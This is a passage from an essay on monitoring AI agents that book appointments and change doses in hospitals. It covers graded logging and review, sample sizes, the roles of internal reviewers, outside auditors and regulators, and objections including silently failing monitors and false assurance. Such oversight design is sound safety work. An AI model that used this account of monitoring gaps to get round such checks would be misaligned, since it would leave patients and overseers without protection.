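| Retention | 30 days | One year, then totals without names | Two years | Two years |
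| Access | The operator's engineers | Reviewers and engineers, without names | Names only for a recorded reason | As grade 3; patients and staff can find out who looked |
| Routine review | Automatic error reports | 300 random actions a month | 300 random approvals a month, by a second doctor | An automatic guard before every action; 3,000 random actions a quarter |
| Trigger for full review | Repeated complaints | A missed urgent appointment, or longer waits for one group | An injury or near miss, or many approvals within seconds | An injury or near miss, a gap in the log, or a serious fault in the sample |

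A sample of 300 actions has a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 1 action in 100, and a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 needs a sample of 3,000 for the same chance. In a full review, people read the complete log of the affected cases and the operator suspends routine deletion. A grade 4 agent would also drop back to grade 3, with a doctor approving each dose, until somebody found the cause. Utah's acne and physical therapy pilots already return to full medical review after a severe event. A new model version should also return the agent to grade 3 for a fixed number of doses, because samples from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

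The grade should apply to each action where possible. If the appointment agent can cancel chemotherapy, those cancellations belong in grade 3 or 4 even though the rest of its work stays in grade 2. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests that thresholds for intervention could also depend on the risk accumulated during a session. For example, an agent that has already moved five of one patient's doses in a session might need approval to move a sixth.

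Bloomfield and Rushby note that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. An appointment agent that wrongly cancels 1 in 1,000 bookings is a nuisance at one clinic, but if it handled a million bookings a day, it would wrongly cancel 1,000 of them, some for patients who are seriously ill.

### Who should review

The hospital's own reviewers and the agent's vendor can see the most and act fastest. They can stop the agent within minutes, and they know that a dose that would look strange elsewhere is normal on the palliative care ward. But they have an interest in favourable results, as Doctronic did when its own doctors judged its software, and they can't see everything. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) warns that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls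 can reach. For example, a hospital's agent might postpone an operation until an insurer approves it, and the insurer's agent might withdraw approval because the date has changed, though each agent's log would look reasonable by itself.

Outside auditors have less at stake in the result, and an auditor that works for many hospitals can compare them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) holds up aviation as a model because its software standards require documentation and outside validation. The paper notes that checks on the most advanced AI systems are largely left to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire. An auditor that depends on a vendor for next year's contract may be reluctant to fail that vendor. The hospital or regulator should therefore choose the auditor and let it select the sample.

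Auditors can also test reviewers, for example by adding a few invented dosing errors to the review queue and counting how many they catch. Auditors would then have a measured detection rate instead of assuming that reviewers recognise every fault. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into scans.

Regulators can compel a company to hand over records, but they rarely have enough staff to read many of them. They are most useful when they check whether the recorder is on, repeat a small part of the auditor's work and investigate serious incidents. They can also share findings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes a structured database of agent failures, modelled on US aviation's confidential reporting system, so that organisations can learn from each other's mistakes.

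The dose agent needs all three kinds of review. For the appointment agent, the hospital's own sample and an occasional outside audit are probably enough, with the regulator involved only after complaints or signs of unequal treatment.

### Objections to the scheme

A grade 4 log would hold a great deal of patient data, and a breach could expose all of it. Separate encryption keys for different readers seem better than recording less or deleting logs sooner, either of which could lose evidence of faults that develop slowly. For the appointment agent, this objection to detailed logging mostly holds, which is why grade 2 omits the context and reasoning traces.

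**Blaming staff.** A log records the exact second when Ana asked the agent to move the morphine, but not the 13 other patients she was looking after. Managers may trust it too much because it looks precise. The hospital should therefore leave staff names out of the dose review and keep the review separate from any disciplinary decision. Airlines accept a similar limit on how they use cockpit recordings. A doctor who approves grade 3 proposals needs protection too. If the hospital sends her 200 proposals a shift, quick approvals are evidence about its staffing as well as about how careful she is.

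**False assurance.** Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that critical safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. A hospital could also complete every review on schedule and learn very little. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* argues that averages create "false confidence". An agent that gets 99.9% of doses right could still be giving tenfold overdoses in the rest. Monitoring can also stop without anyone noticing, and *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives the example of heating and ventilation systems whose logs stop after updates.

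Better reporting would help with part of this. An operator that reports "no faults found in 250 renewals" should have to add that the true fault rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because the result sounds reassuring on its own. The operator should also send the monitor a known test error every day and raise an alarm if the monitor doesn't respond.

A small operator, such as a hospital that changes 50 doses a night, makes about 4,500 changes a quarter, so reading 3,000 of them would be excessive. If 200 hospitals use the same version of the agent, an auditor can draw the 3,000 from all of them, taking 15 from each. The pooled sample would reveal faults in the agent itself but could easily miss a mistake in one hospital's setup, so each hospital would still need to test its own settings and run its own guard.

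Some operators won't be able to afford every check on their agents. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 US case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. A small clinic could similarly compare the price of a check with the harm it might prevent. It can reasonably skip expensive checks on an agent that books appointments. If it can't pay for the checks on an agent that changes doses, it should continue to have a doctor approve each change.
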